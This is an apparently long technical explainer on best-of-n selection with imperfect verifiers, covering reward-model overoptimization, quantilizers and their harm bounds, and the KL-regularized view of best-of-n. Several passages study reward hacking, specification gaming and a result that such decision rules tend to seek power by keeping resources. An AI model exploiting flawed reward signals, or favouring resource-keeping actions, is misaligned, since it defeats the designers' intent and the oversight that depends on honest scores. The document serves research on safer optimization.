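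When every answer is either right or wrong, maximizing win rate is the same as maximizing average true reward. In this case, both papers conclude that tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. Their conclusions differ for tasks with a wide range of outcomes, where win rate is a poor guide if some mistakes do far more harm than others.

Sriraman and Block also propose a rule that removes the harm caused by a large n. The rule, a form of quantilizer, draws n candidates and picks at random from the top 1/M by score. The density ratio then stays near M no matter how large n is. They prove that Huang and colleagues' method can be arbitrarily worse than this rule when win rate is the goal.

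### What experiments found

Cobbe and colleagues had already seen this decline in early experiments on GSM8K, where their verifier improved results only up to about 400 samples. They attributed the later fall to a growing risk of finding incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. They got better results by taking a vote among the highest-scoring solutions. The vote worked best with the top three to five solutions out of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200.

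Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically. Asking people to judge every output would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments, and ran best-of-n against the proxies with up to 60,000 samples. The average gold reward, measured from its starting level, fitted the formula

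d · (α − β·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from π₀ and grows slowly with n. α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Gold reward therefore rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. Larger proxies and more training data generally led to higher gold reward. The design makes it possible to measure a "true" reward exactly, but the gold standard is itself a learned model.

Khalaf and colleagues used a similar design to test the hacking threshold. They treated the scores of AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the true reward. They then trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell as n increased, so the right choice of n captured the peak. In runs where a proxy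 disagreed with AlpacaRM throughout, the best choice was to ignore the proxy's scores and return a random response.

For math problems, answer keys provide the true reward. Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses per problem and drew smaller sets from them to simulate different values of n. The table shows their GSM8K results for the language model Phi-3-Mini, as the percentage gain in accuracy over a single sample. They fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n and tuned β for the pessimistic method.

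| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers with the weakest reward model was worse than taking the first answer. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-n did as well as the pessimistic method or slightly better. Many differences across the three benchmarks were not statistically significant, and the comparison favored the pessimistic method because β was tuned and n was not. Huang and colleagues suggest that the methods performed similarly because answers were graded only as right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-n does well.

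### Comparing the remedies

Developers can respond to verifier errors by choosing n carefully, picking less greedily, lowering suspicious scores or taking a vote.

Soft best-of-n is a way of picking less greedily. It draws n candidates and chooses candidate i with probability

e^(k·s(aᵢ)) / Σ e^(k·s(aⱼ)), summed over all n candidates

Soft selection with a very large k is ordinary best-of-n, while k = 0 picks a candidate at random. With many samples, soft selection approximates the KL-regularized optimum. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) report in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that this smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor. Khalaf and colleagues tested soft selection on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using an artificial proxy that matched the true reward except at the top, where higher scores meant lower true reward. Even when this mismatch affected only the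 top 5% of responses, soft selection with a tuned k had about 10% higher true reward than best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onward.

The table compares the rules on the example in which 1 in 1,000 candidates is worthless and scores highest. It uses each rule's best setting, takes score percentiles as the scores, and assumes a very large number of samples for every rule except best-of-n.

| Rule | Best setting | Largest density ratio | Expected true utility |
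|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 31 | 31 | 0.939 |
| Soft best-of-n | k = 32 | 32 | 0.938 |
| Pessimistic method | β = 0.003 | 26 | 0.949 |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | M = 22 | 22 | 0.956 |

All four rules work by limiting how much they raise the chance of selecting a worthless candidate, and their best results are similar. Only the last three let a developer raise n without causing a collapse. But the best values of k, β and M depend on how common the high-scoring failures are, so choosing them requires the same hard-to-obtain information as tuning n.

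### Penalizing unfamiliar candidates

The rules in the table treat candidates with the same score alike. The optimizer's curse suggests that a better rule would discount a score more when it is likely to be wrong. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, propose an inexpensive way to do this, which they call "caution". They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical responses. On unfamiliar responses its predictions tend to be poor, so its squared prediction error, e(a), serves as a warning that the score may be unreliable. The program then applies the usual argmax to

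s(a) − k · e(a)

where k sets the strength of the penalty. Training the network requires responses sampled from the language model, but no labels that show which responses are good.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the OASST reward model and up to 512 samples. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, but also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, which has varied reasoning tasks. The table shows accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

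| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and improved accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is larger because it is relative and compares caution's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at n = 512.

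On the other two benchmarks, picking the most familiar response worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. The scores were misleading on these tasks, and a moderate penalty only partly corrected them. Any remedy that still relies mainly on the verifier's score could have the same problem.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. In an example that Yu and colleagues analyze, the reward model ranked a long, wrong, improperly formatted answer first out of 1,000 answers. Caution moved it to 996th. On a different problem, caution raised a short, correct, properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Typical responses follow the required format, so the penalty favors answers that do, even if it can't detect faulty reasoning.

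Versions of the small network that predicted the reward model's features more accurately were slightly worse at selection, because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well. When the researchers replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. The method also has an inherent drawback: an agent that penalizes unfamiliar actions will reject some excellent ones along with those the verifier overrates.

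### Voting among winners

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Majority of the Bests* that best-of-n is often unreliable on a single question. In their test on 500 mathematics questions, best-of-64 was right between 10% and 90% of the time on about 175 of them, because its answer depended on which candidates it drew. If the correct answer is the most likely winner on such a question, running best-of-n many times and taking the most common result will find it.

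Repeating the whole procedure would be expensive, so the method reuses the candidates it already has:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Form thousands of random subsets of size m from these candidates, allowing repeats.
3. Take the highest-scoring candidate in each subset.
4. Return the final answer that appears most often among these winners.

The subsets must be much smaller than N. If m = N, the top-scoring candidate appears in a subset with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 63%. It wins whenever it appears, so the vote would always return the same answer as best-of-n. With N = 1,000 and m = 31, a single worthless candidate with the highest score would win only 3% of the subsets, so the other candidates could outvote it if enough of them agreed.

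Rakhsha and colleagues tested three language models with two reward models on five benchmarks and reported consistent improvements over best-of-n in 25 of the 30 combinations. The table shows accuracy with 128 samples for three of these combinations. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all candidates that give the same answer.

| Model, reward model and benchmark | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Majority of the Bests |
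|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ArmoRM, MATH500 | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM, MATH500 | 64.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM, CommonsenseQA | 77.7% | 76.2% | 54.9% | 77.4% |

In the first row, a majority vote that ignores the reward model provides most of the gain over best-of-n. The second row gives better evidence for combining votes and scores, because the combination beats both kinds of voting by at least 2.5 percentage points. In the last row, best-of-n does slightly better than voting among its winners.

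Voting fails when the reward model's mistakes all favor the same wrong answer, because that answer then wins most subsets. It also requires answers that a program can compare. Two solutions to a math problem often end in the same number, but two patches for the same bug rarely have identical text. To use the method for actions, a developer would first need to decide which actions count as the same, for example by grouping patches that behave identically on a set of test inputs.

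## How close is best-of-n to a quantilizer?

In the example with worthless candidates, choosing at random from the top 1/M of scores did slightly better than best-of-n. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed this kind of rule, called a quantilizer, in *Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization* (2016), and proved a limit on the harm it can do. The same limit applies to best-of-n, which is equivalent to a quantilizer whose cutoff varies at random from run to run.

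### Taylor's definition and guarantee

A q-quantilizer draws an action at random from the top fraction q of π₀, ranked by score. Actions above the cutoff are 1/q times as likely as under π₀, and actions below it have probability zero. If an action straddles the cutoff, it gets the remaining probability. A 1-quantilizer is the same as π₀. As q shrinks toward 0, the quantilizer approaches a maximizer over the actions that π₀ can produce.

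Taylor ranked actions by expected utility, but the utility function might omit some of what the designers care about. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work, gives the example of a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. If π₀ is the distribution of actions that a human trader would take, strategies that crash the market are rare under π₀, and a quantilizer can do better than the average trader without making those strategies much more common.

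To state the guarantee, let c(a) be a cost of action a that the score leaves out, with c(a) ≥ 0, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses a. Since Q(a) is at most π₀(a)/q,

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (π₀(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) · Σ π₀(a)·c(a)

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost under π₀. The factor is 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer. The proof requires only that c is never negative, so the bound covers costs that nobody thought of. Setting c to 1 for harmful actions and 0 for all others gives a bound on the probability of harm.

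MIRI uses this property to answer an objection to satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. A satisficer might build a powerful maximizer and give it the task, because that could be good enough. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to do this as π₀ is.

### The same bound for best-of-n

Best-of-n never makes an action more than n times as likely as π₀ does, so the same proof works with n in place of 1/q. The expected cost of best-of-n is therefore at most n times that of π₀, the same bound as for a 1/n-quantilizer.

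Suppose a set of dangerous actions has probability 0.001 under π₀ and outscores everything else. Best-of-100 chooses from it with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. The 0.01-quantilizer chooses from it with probability 0.001/0.01, or 10%. The quantilizer reaches the 10% bound, while best-of-n stays just below it because several of its 100 draws sometimes land in the set and only one can be chosen.

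The two rules differ more when the dangerous actions score a little lower. If these actions lie between quantiles 0.980 and 0.981, the 0.01-quantilizer never chooses them, but best-of-100 chooses one 1.4% of the time. This can happen because, in 37% of runs, none of the 100 candidates is in the top 1% of π₀, so best-of-100 chooses an action below the top 1%.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same probability to bound the effect of a verifier flaw among the highest scores. If two verifiers are equally informative except in the top fraction δ of scores, their expected true rewards under best-of-n differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n times the range of possible rewards. For δ = 0.001 and n = 10, this is about 1% of the range. A developer who tests with 10 samples could therefore miss a flaw that would be serious with 1,000.

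### Best-of-n as a quantilizer with a random q

Suppose n is at least 2 and there are no ties. Replace each candidate's score with its percentile, so that the n percentiles are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Let w be the winner's percentile and v the runner-up's. Queen's University's *Order Statistics*, a set of lecture notes, derives the joint density of any two values in a sorted sample. For the top two of n uniform values, it is

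f(v, w) = n(n − 1) · v^(n−2), for 0 < v < w < 1

The factor n(n − 1) is the number of ways to choose which candidates finish first and second, and v^(n−2) is the probability that all the others fall below v. Since w doesn't appear on the right-hand side, every value of w between v and 1 is equally likely once v is known. The winner is therefore distributed as a single draw from π₀ conditioned on beating the runner-up, which is how a quantilizer with q = 1 − v chooses.

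Integrating over w gives the density of v, and substituting q = 1 − v gives

density of q = n(n − 1) · q · (1 − q)^(n−2)

Best-of-n has the same distribution over actions as a procedure that draws q from the Beta distribution with parameters 2 and n − 1 and then runs a q-quantilizer. The mean of q is 2/(n + 1). With n = 10, q averages 0.18 but falls below 0.1 in 26% of runs. If ties are possible and the program breaks them at random, the result still holds for a quantilizer that divides the probability among actions tied at the cutoff in proportion to π₀.

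The mean percentile of a q-quantilizer is 1 − q/2, so the average over random values of q depends only on the mean of q. It is 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1), as the direct calculation gave. The cost bound is proportional to 1/q, and the average of 1/q is n. This is almost twice what the mean of q would suggest, because the runs with a very small q contribute so much. As a result, best-of-n has the mean percentile of a quantilizer with q = 2/(n + 1), but only the cost guarantee of one with q = 1/n. For n = 10:

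| | Best-of-10 | Quantilizer, q = 1/10 | Quantilizer, q = 2/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean percentile | 0.909 | 0.950 | 0.909 |
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Chance of choosing from the top 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.55% |
| Chance of choosing from below the top 10% | 35% | 0% | 45% |

A quantilizer with the same largest density ratio as best-of-n has a higher mean percentile. If the quantilizer is instead set to match best-of-n's mean percentile, it is little more than half as likely as best-of-n to choose from the very top, where a verifier's worst errors may be.

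### What each rule is optimal for

Among all rules whose density ratio is at most 1/q, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score, because it gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows. Taylor also proved that no other rule has a better guarantee. If a rule makes some action 1/q times as likely as π₀ does, all the hidden cost could fall on that action, so the rule's worst case is at least as bad as the quantilizer's.

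Best-of-n takes the highest-scoring candidate in every set, so no other rule for choosing one of n independent candidates has a higher expected score. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-N Sampling* finds that best-of-n also comes very close to the best trade-off between win rate and KL divergence from π₀.

Sriraman and Block's rule approximates a quantilizer, but it needs more candidates than best-of-n. Taking one of the best 10 out of 100 keeps the density ratio at or below 10 and raises the mean percentile from 0.909, the figure for best-of-10, to 0.946. Taking one of the best 100 out of 1,000 raises it to just under 0.950. These gains are small for ten and a hundred times as many samples, so best-of-n can be a sensible choice when samples take a lot of compute.

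When samples are cheap, the comparison depends on hidden costs. Suppose an action's true utility is its score percentile minus a hidden cost that averages k under π₀. In the worst case, the two rules have these expected utilities:

- **q-quantilizer:** 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k), where it equals 1 − √(2k).
- **Best-of-n:** n/(n + 1) − kn, which is highest near n = 1/√k, where it is about 1 − 2√k.

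For k = 0.001, the guarantee is 0.955 for the quantilizer and 0.938 for best-of-n. For small k, the best-of-n guarantee falls short of 1 by about √2 times as much as the quantilizer's. If k is 0.5 or more, the best quantilizer has q = 1, so a developer who relies on the guarantee should ignore the scores and draw once from π₀.

A designer who knows where the failures are can do better than either rule. In the example where the top 0.1% of candidates are worthless, sampling only between the 98th and 99th percentiles gives an average utility of 0.986, compared with 0.956 for the best quantilizer. But if the worthless candidates were in that band instead, this rule would be 100 times as likely as π₀ to choose them. A quantilizer keeps the top of the ranking because its guarantee does not depend on knowing where the failures are.

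Gui and colleagues measured "tail excess", the average true reward of the top-scoring fraction of responses minus the average for all responses. This is what a quantilizer gains over a single draw. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with the Tulu reward model. When they gave Tulu both the question and the answer, the top 1% of answers were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average. When they gave it only the answer, the top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average, so a 0.01-quantilizer would do worse than a random draw. In the answer-only test, best-of-n accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower at n = 256.

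The missing question alone didn't explain the failure, because accuracy didn't decline significantly when the researchers masked the question but kept the input's format. In public data covering five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt, they found that failures at the highest scores were rare and occurred only in code generation.

### Why a quantilizer randomizes

An expected-utility maximizer has no reason to randomize unless several options are tied for best. A quantilizer randomizes among options with different scores, so it isn't maximizing the expected score. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, an author contrasts quantilizers with agents whose utility rises more slowly as they gain more, which are cautious but still maximize expected utility. The author also calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

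The guarantee requires the randomness. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if there is a continuum of actions, any single action has probability zero under π₀. A rule that always takes one action therefore has no limit on its density ratio or its hidden cost. This is true even if the rule maximizes a weighted sum of the score and similarity to human behavior, because it still picks one action.

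The argmax in best-of-n is deterministic, so the randomness comes entirely from drawing the candidates. The bound applies before the draw. If a dangerous action has the highest score among the drawn candidates, the program is certain to carry it out.

### When imitating or maximizing is better

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the score can overstate an action's value but never understate it. Carey examines what happens without that assumption. He writes true utility as U(a) + I(a), where U is the explicit reward, which corresponds to the score here, and I is everything it omits. He assumes that the average of I under π₀ is at least −k, on the ground that human demonstrators may forget to mention a danger but mostly avoid it in practice. The best guarantee then depends on the possible values of I:

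| Limit on the omitted part I | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| At most c | Quantilizer | Its average U − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c | Maximizer or imitator, whichever guarantees more | Highest U − c, or average U under π₀ − k |
| None | Imitator | Average U under π₀ − k |

The imitator draws from π₀. With c = 0, the first row is Taylor's result. A positive c weakens it because hidden benefits can offset hidden costs in the average. If half the actions under π₀ have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden cost of 10, I averages 0, but a 0.5-quantilizer might choose only from the costly half and lose 10 every time. MIRI mentions a related limitation in its summary, that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions often have very high or very low expected utility.

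In the second row, there is less reason for caution because the possible loss is limited. If U runs from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.5 and the omitted part can't subtract more than 0.2, a maximizer is guaranteed at least 0.8, while an imitator's guarantee is at most 0.5. No quantilizer between these extremes improves on the better of the two guarantees. In the third row, any departure from π₀ could be arbitrarily bad.

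Best-of-n has the first row's guarantee, with 1/n replacing q in the last two terms. This row seems to fit a coding agent best, because a patch that looks good may do great hidden damage but seldom has great hidden benefits.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the explicit reward differed from the true one. In Mountain Car, for example, the explicit reward was how far right the car was, while the true goal was to reach the finish line quickly. He trained neural networks to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. He compared them with networks that imitated all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning on the explicit reward.

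The quantilizers earned more true reward than reinforcement learning on all three tasks. But one of them substantially beat plain imitation only on Hopper, a hopping-robot task. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though one of those tasks, Video Pinball, was the only one to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The networks only approximate a true quantilizer, which may explain the mismatch between theory and results. The experiments are better evidence against maximizing a flawed reward than for choosing a quantilizer over imitation.

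### The guarantee depends on π₀

The guarantee limits harm only relative to π₀. If π₀ produces dangerous actions 2% of the time and they score highest, best-of-100 chooses one 87% of the time and a 0.01-quantilizer always does. The bound n·p exceeds 1 here, so it gives no protection. The guarantee also covers only a single decision, and many decisions together can carry more risk.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes both rules with a π₀ that makes every option equally likely. If one set of options contains several copies of another, then under most assignments of utilities, both rules are at least as likely to choose from the larger set. Keeping resources usually leaves an agent with more options than giving them up, so both rules tend to favor keeping them. Neither rule corrects for a π₀ that gives most of its probability to options that keep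 resources.

Filtering can make π₀ safer. If a safety check catches 95% of the dangerous actions in the first example, the probability that a draw is dangerous and passes the check is 0.1%, compared with a 2% probability of a dangerous draw without the check. Best-of-100 then chooses a dangerous action at most 9.5% of the time. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies unsafe outputs that pass a learned check. The risk depends on how often π₀ produces such outputs and how highly the reward model scores them.

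LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Language models make quantilizers easy to approximate, because a program can sample a model's outputs and score them. Researchers disagree about whether this approximation adds any safety.

Skeptics point out that a language model may not be a safe π₀. A prompt that asks for the actions of a good person can still produce those of a careless or deceptive one. Making q smaller improves performance but weakens the guarantee in proportion, so a quantilized model has a worse guarantee than the same model sampled once. Defenders reply that a quantilizer should be compared with a system that maximizes the score without staying close to π₀. If the model's ordinary outputs are safe and the task needs only light filtering, a quantilizer gets most of the benefit while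 multiplying a small risk by a small factor.

The disagreement depends largely on how likely success is under π₀ compared with harm. Suppose one draw in a million is harmful. If one draw in 20 is good enough, 60 draws include a good one 95% of the time, and the probability of choosing a harmful action is at most 0.006%. If only one draw in a million is good enough, a 95% chance of success takes about three million draws, and the bound on harm is useless. The defenders' case is therefore strongest for tasks the model already does fairly often, and weakest for those such as finding a cure for cancer, where success would require very unusual actions.

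### Is a quantilizer an optimizer with limited bits?

LessWrong also lists a 2021 post that equates a quantilizer with an optimizer whose output has a limited length. The argument compares a quantilizer with q = 2^(−b) to a perfect optimizer that can output only b bits, and it has two parts:

1. Suppose π₀ favors strategies with short descriptions. The best strategy that b bits can describe then has a probability of roughly 2^(−b) under π₀, so everything in the top 2^(−b) scores about as well or better.
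2. Suppose a pseudorandom generator produces a fixed list of draws from π₀. About one entry in 2^b is in the top 2^(−b), and it takes about b bits to give the position of the first such entry. An optimizer can therefore match the quantilizer's score by outputting that position.

On this view, quantilizing only restricts an AI's output, and critics already consider such restrictions an inadequate safeguard. In best-of-n, choosing one of n candidates takes log₂(n) bits, or about 6.6 bits for 100 candidates.

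The equivalence concerns scores, not hidden costs. An optimizer with limited output can put all its probability on one action that π₀ almost never takes, so Taylor's bound doesn't apply to it. The argument also leaves out a fixed number of extra bits, such as those needed to specify the generator. Each extra bit halves q and doubles the bound on cost, so 20 extra bits raise the bound by a factor of about a million. But the objection is right that a few bits can do great harm if one of the listed options is dangerous. Seven bits are enough to pick out the worst of 100 candidates, and only a safe π₀ can keep that candidate off the list.

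## How is best-of-n related to KL-regularized optimization?

A quantilizer caps how much more likely an action can become than it is under π₀. Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually penalize the change instead, by maximizing the average score minus a term proportional to the KL divergence from π₀. Best-of-n has no explicit penalty, but its distribution exactly solves a problem of this kind, with an action's rank in place of its score.

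### The objective and its solution

The KL divergence of a distribution π from π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/π₀(a))

with natural logarithms. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = Σ π(a)·s(a) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where β > 0 is the price of moving away from π₀. The distribution with the highest J is

π_β(a) = π₀(a) · e^(s(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(b) · e^(s(b)/β)

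Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that this is the solution, take logarithms and rearrange the formula to get s(a) = β·log(π_β(a)/π₀(a)) + β·log Z. Substituting this for s(a) in the objective gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β · KL(π‖π_β)

The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π_β, so π_β is the only maximizer.

Suppose π₀ produces an ordinary patch with score 0 in 90% of draws and a better patch with score 1 in the other 10%. With β = 0.5, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so π_β produces the better patch 45% of the time. This probability approaches 10% as β grows and 100% as β approaches 0. With β still at 0.5, doubling both scores raises the probability from 45% to 86%, while best-of-10 selects the better patch 65% of the time with either set of scores.

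In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) derive the same formula for the closely related problem of maximizing the average score while keeping the KL divergence within a limit. β is then the value at which the divergence equals the limit.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

At score percentile t, the density ratio of best-of-n is n·t^(n−1), and its logarithm is log n + (n−1)·log t. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the winners. The average of log t for the winner is

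∫ log t · n·t^(n−1) dt = −1/n, from t = 0 to 1

and therefore

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 0.19 for n = 2, 1.40 for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has a divergence of log n, which is higher by almost 1 when n is large.

The calculation assumes that the program never draws the same output twice. Several papers, including Stiennon et al. and Gao et al., treat the formula as exact for language models, but Beirami et al. prove that it is only an upper bound when the number of possible outputs is finite. To see why, we can arrange the outputs along a line from 0 to 1 in order of increasing score, giving each a segment as long as its probability under π₀. A draw from π₀ is then a random point on the line, and best-of-n takes the rightmost of n points. The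 formula gives the divergence for points, but the program returns only the output whose segment contains the point. Merging points into segments can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so it can't increase the divergence.

The bound can be very loose. In the earlier example of a good and a bad output with probability 1/2 each, the density ratio stays below 2, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 5.91 for n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues also show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. With n = 10 and every output rarer than one in a million, the error is below 0.0002. The formula is therefore a reliable estimate of the divergence for long and varied texts, but not for an agent that picks from a dozen commands or a model that writes the same patch 90% of the time.

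For those cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on ε, the probability that π₀ gives to the output that won. Its simplest version averages

log((1 − (1 − ε)^n) / ε)

over many runs. With ε = 1/2 this is close to log 2, as it should be. With a tiny ε it is close to log n, which is too high by (n−1)/n, and a refined version removes most of this excess. They conjecture that the refined version never underestimates the divergence on average. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests agree with the conjecture, but they have no proof.

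### The utility that best-of-n maximizes

The density ratio of best-of-n can be written as an exponential:

n·t^(n−1) = n · e^((n−1)·log t)

This has the form e^(s/β)/Z, with log t in place of the score, β = 1/(n−1) and Z = 1/n. So when ties never occur, best-of-n is exactly the distribution that maximizes

average of log t − KL/(n−1)

The table compares some other rules by this objective for n = 10, where each unit of divergence costs 1/9.

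| Rule | Average log t | Cost of divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw from π₀ | −1.000 | 0 | −1.000 |
| Best-of-10 | −0.100 | 0.156 | −0.256 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/10 | −0.052 | 0.256 | −0.308 |
| Best-of-100 | −0.010 | 0.402 | −0.412 |

The utility here is the logarithm of the candidate's rank under π₀. It is 0 at the top of the ranking, −0.69 at the median and −4.6 at the 1st percentile. Moving from the median to the 99th percentile gains 0.68, but moving from the 99th to the 99.99th gains only 0.01. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), which derives the identity for language models, concludes that best-of-n is better described as avoiding bad outputs than as seeking excellent ones. It conjectures that this property and insensitivity to the scale of the scores make best-of-n more robust to reward hacking than the usual objective. The insensitivity helps when the verifier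 gives one bad candidate an extremely high score, since a score of a million has no more effect than any other winning score, but it doesn't help when bad candidates merely rank first, as in the earlier example where best-of-1,000 did worse than a random draw.

A rank-based utility also differs from the utilities of decision theory because it depends on π₀. If a new prompt makes the model produce more bad patches, every decent patch moves up the ranking and its log t rises, even though its consequences haven't changed.

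When the same output can appear more than once, Sessa and colleagues add a correction to log t. It lies between 0 and log(n)/(n−1), so it is at most 0.26 for n = 10. Because the correction depends on n, changing n when outputs can repeat alters the utility as well as the weight on the KL divergence.

Best-of-n is the KL-regularized optimum for the score itself only if the score is a linear function of log t. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove this in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* and show that it requires the scores to have a maximum b, with the shortfall b − s following an exponential distribution. If the average shortfall is m, best-of-n is the optimum at β = m/(n−1).

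Their theorem requires a continuous range of outputs, but it nearly holds for a large finite number. For d equally likely outputs whose scores follow the same logarithmic pattern, they show that the divergence between the two distributions is about n/(8(n−2)·d²), which is about 0.00002 when n = 10 and d = 100. Having finitely many outputs is therefore a minor obstacle to applying the theorem compared with the shape of the score distribution, which there is no reason to expect to be exponential.

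### Paying to depart from a prior

The same objective had appeared earlier in a theory of bounded rationality, the study of decision-makers with limited time and computing power. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe a decision-maker who starts with habitual choice probabilities p₀ and changes them to p after considering the utilities U. The change takes effort. They assume that the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities depends only on the probabilities involved, adds up over successive steps and varies monotonically with probability. Only a multiple of the logarithm meets these conditions, and the decision-maker therefore maximizes

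Σ p(x)·U(x) − (1/α) · Σ p(x)·log(p(x)/p₀(x))

This is the KL-regularized objective with β = 1/α. Ortega and Braun call α (β in their notation) the resource parameter. As α approaches infinity, the decision-maker becomes a perfect maximizer. At α = 0 it keeps its default behavior, and a negative α makes it favor the worst outcomes.

For best-of-n, π₀ is the habit and α equals n − 1, the number of samples after the first. The theory also gives each decision problem a certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed utility that would be equally good with no KL penalty. It equals β·log Z, which for best-of-n is −log(n)/(n−1). Exponentiating this gives a percentile of n^(−1/(n−1)), or 0.77 for n = 10 and 0.95 for n = 100. After subtracting its KL penalty, best-of-10 is therefore worth as much as a guaranteed action at the 77th percentile with no penalty.

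KL divergence grows much more slowly than computation as n increases. Going from 10 samples to 1,000 multiplies the computation by 100 but the KL divergence only by about 4. A developer who wants to weigh better actions against computing time therefore has to use the actual computing time per sample, as in the stopping problems discussed earlier.

Best-of-n does not explicitly trade off percentile against divergence, because it computes neither. The 2014 paper *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* describes a similar situation, in which a planning process that stops early looks to an outside observer as if it were explicitly optimizing expected utility minus an information cost. Best-of-n is a clean example, since stopping after n samples produces the optimal distribution without any optimization over distributions.

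### How close best-of-n comes to the best trade-off

Since a candidate's mean percentile is its chance of beating a fresh draw from π₀, researchers often judge a rule by its mean percentile, or win rate, at a given KL divergence. The best rule by this standard is the KL-regularized optimum with t itself as the score, whose density ratio is proportional to e^(c·t) for some constant c. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-N Sampling* gives its mean percentile and its divergence:

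mean percentile = 1 − 1/c + 1/(e^c − 1)

KL = c · (mean percentile) − log((e^c − 1)/c)

Best-of-10 has a divergence of 1.403. Setting the second formula equal to this gives c ≈ 11.05. A quantilizer has the same divergence when log(1/q) = 1.403, or q ≈ 0.246.

| Rule with a KL divergence of 1.403 | Mean percentile | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, e^(c·t) | 0.9095 | 11.0 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.9091 | 10.0 |
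| Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | 0.877 | 4.1 |

Best-of-10 falls only 0.0004 short of the best mean percentile possible at the same KL divergence. The shortfall is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n reaches 0.667 and the optimum is 0.676. The two rules are so similar because log t, where t is the percentile, is almost linear near the top of the ranking. At t = 0.9, for example, log t is −0.105 and t − 1 is −0.1. When n is large, most winners come from this region, so maximizing the average log percentile is nearly the same as maximizing the average percentile.

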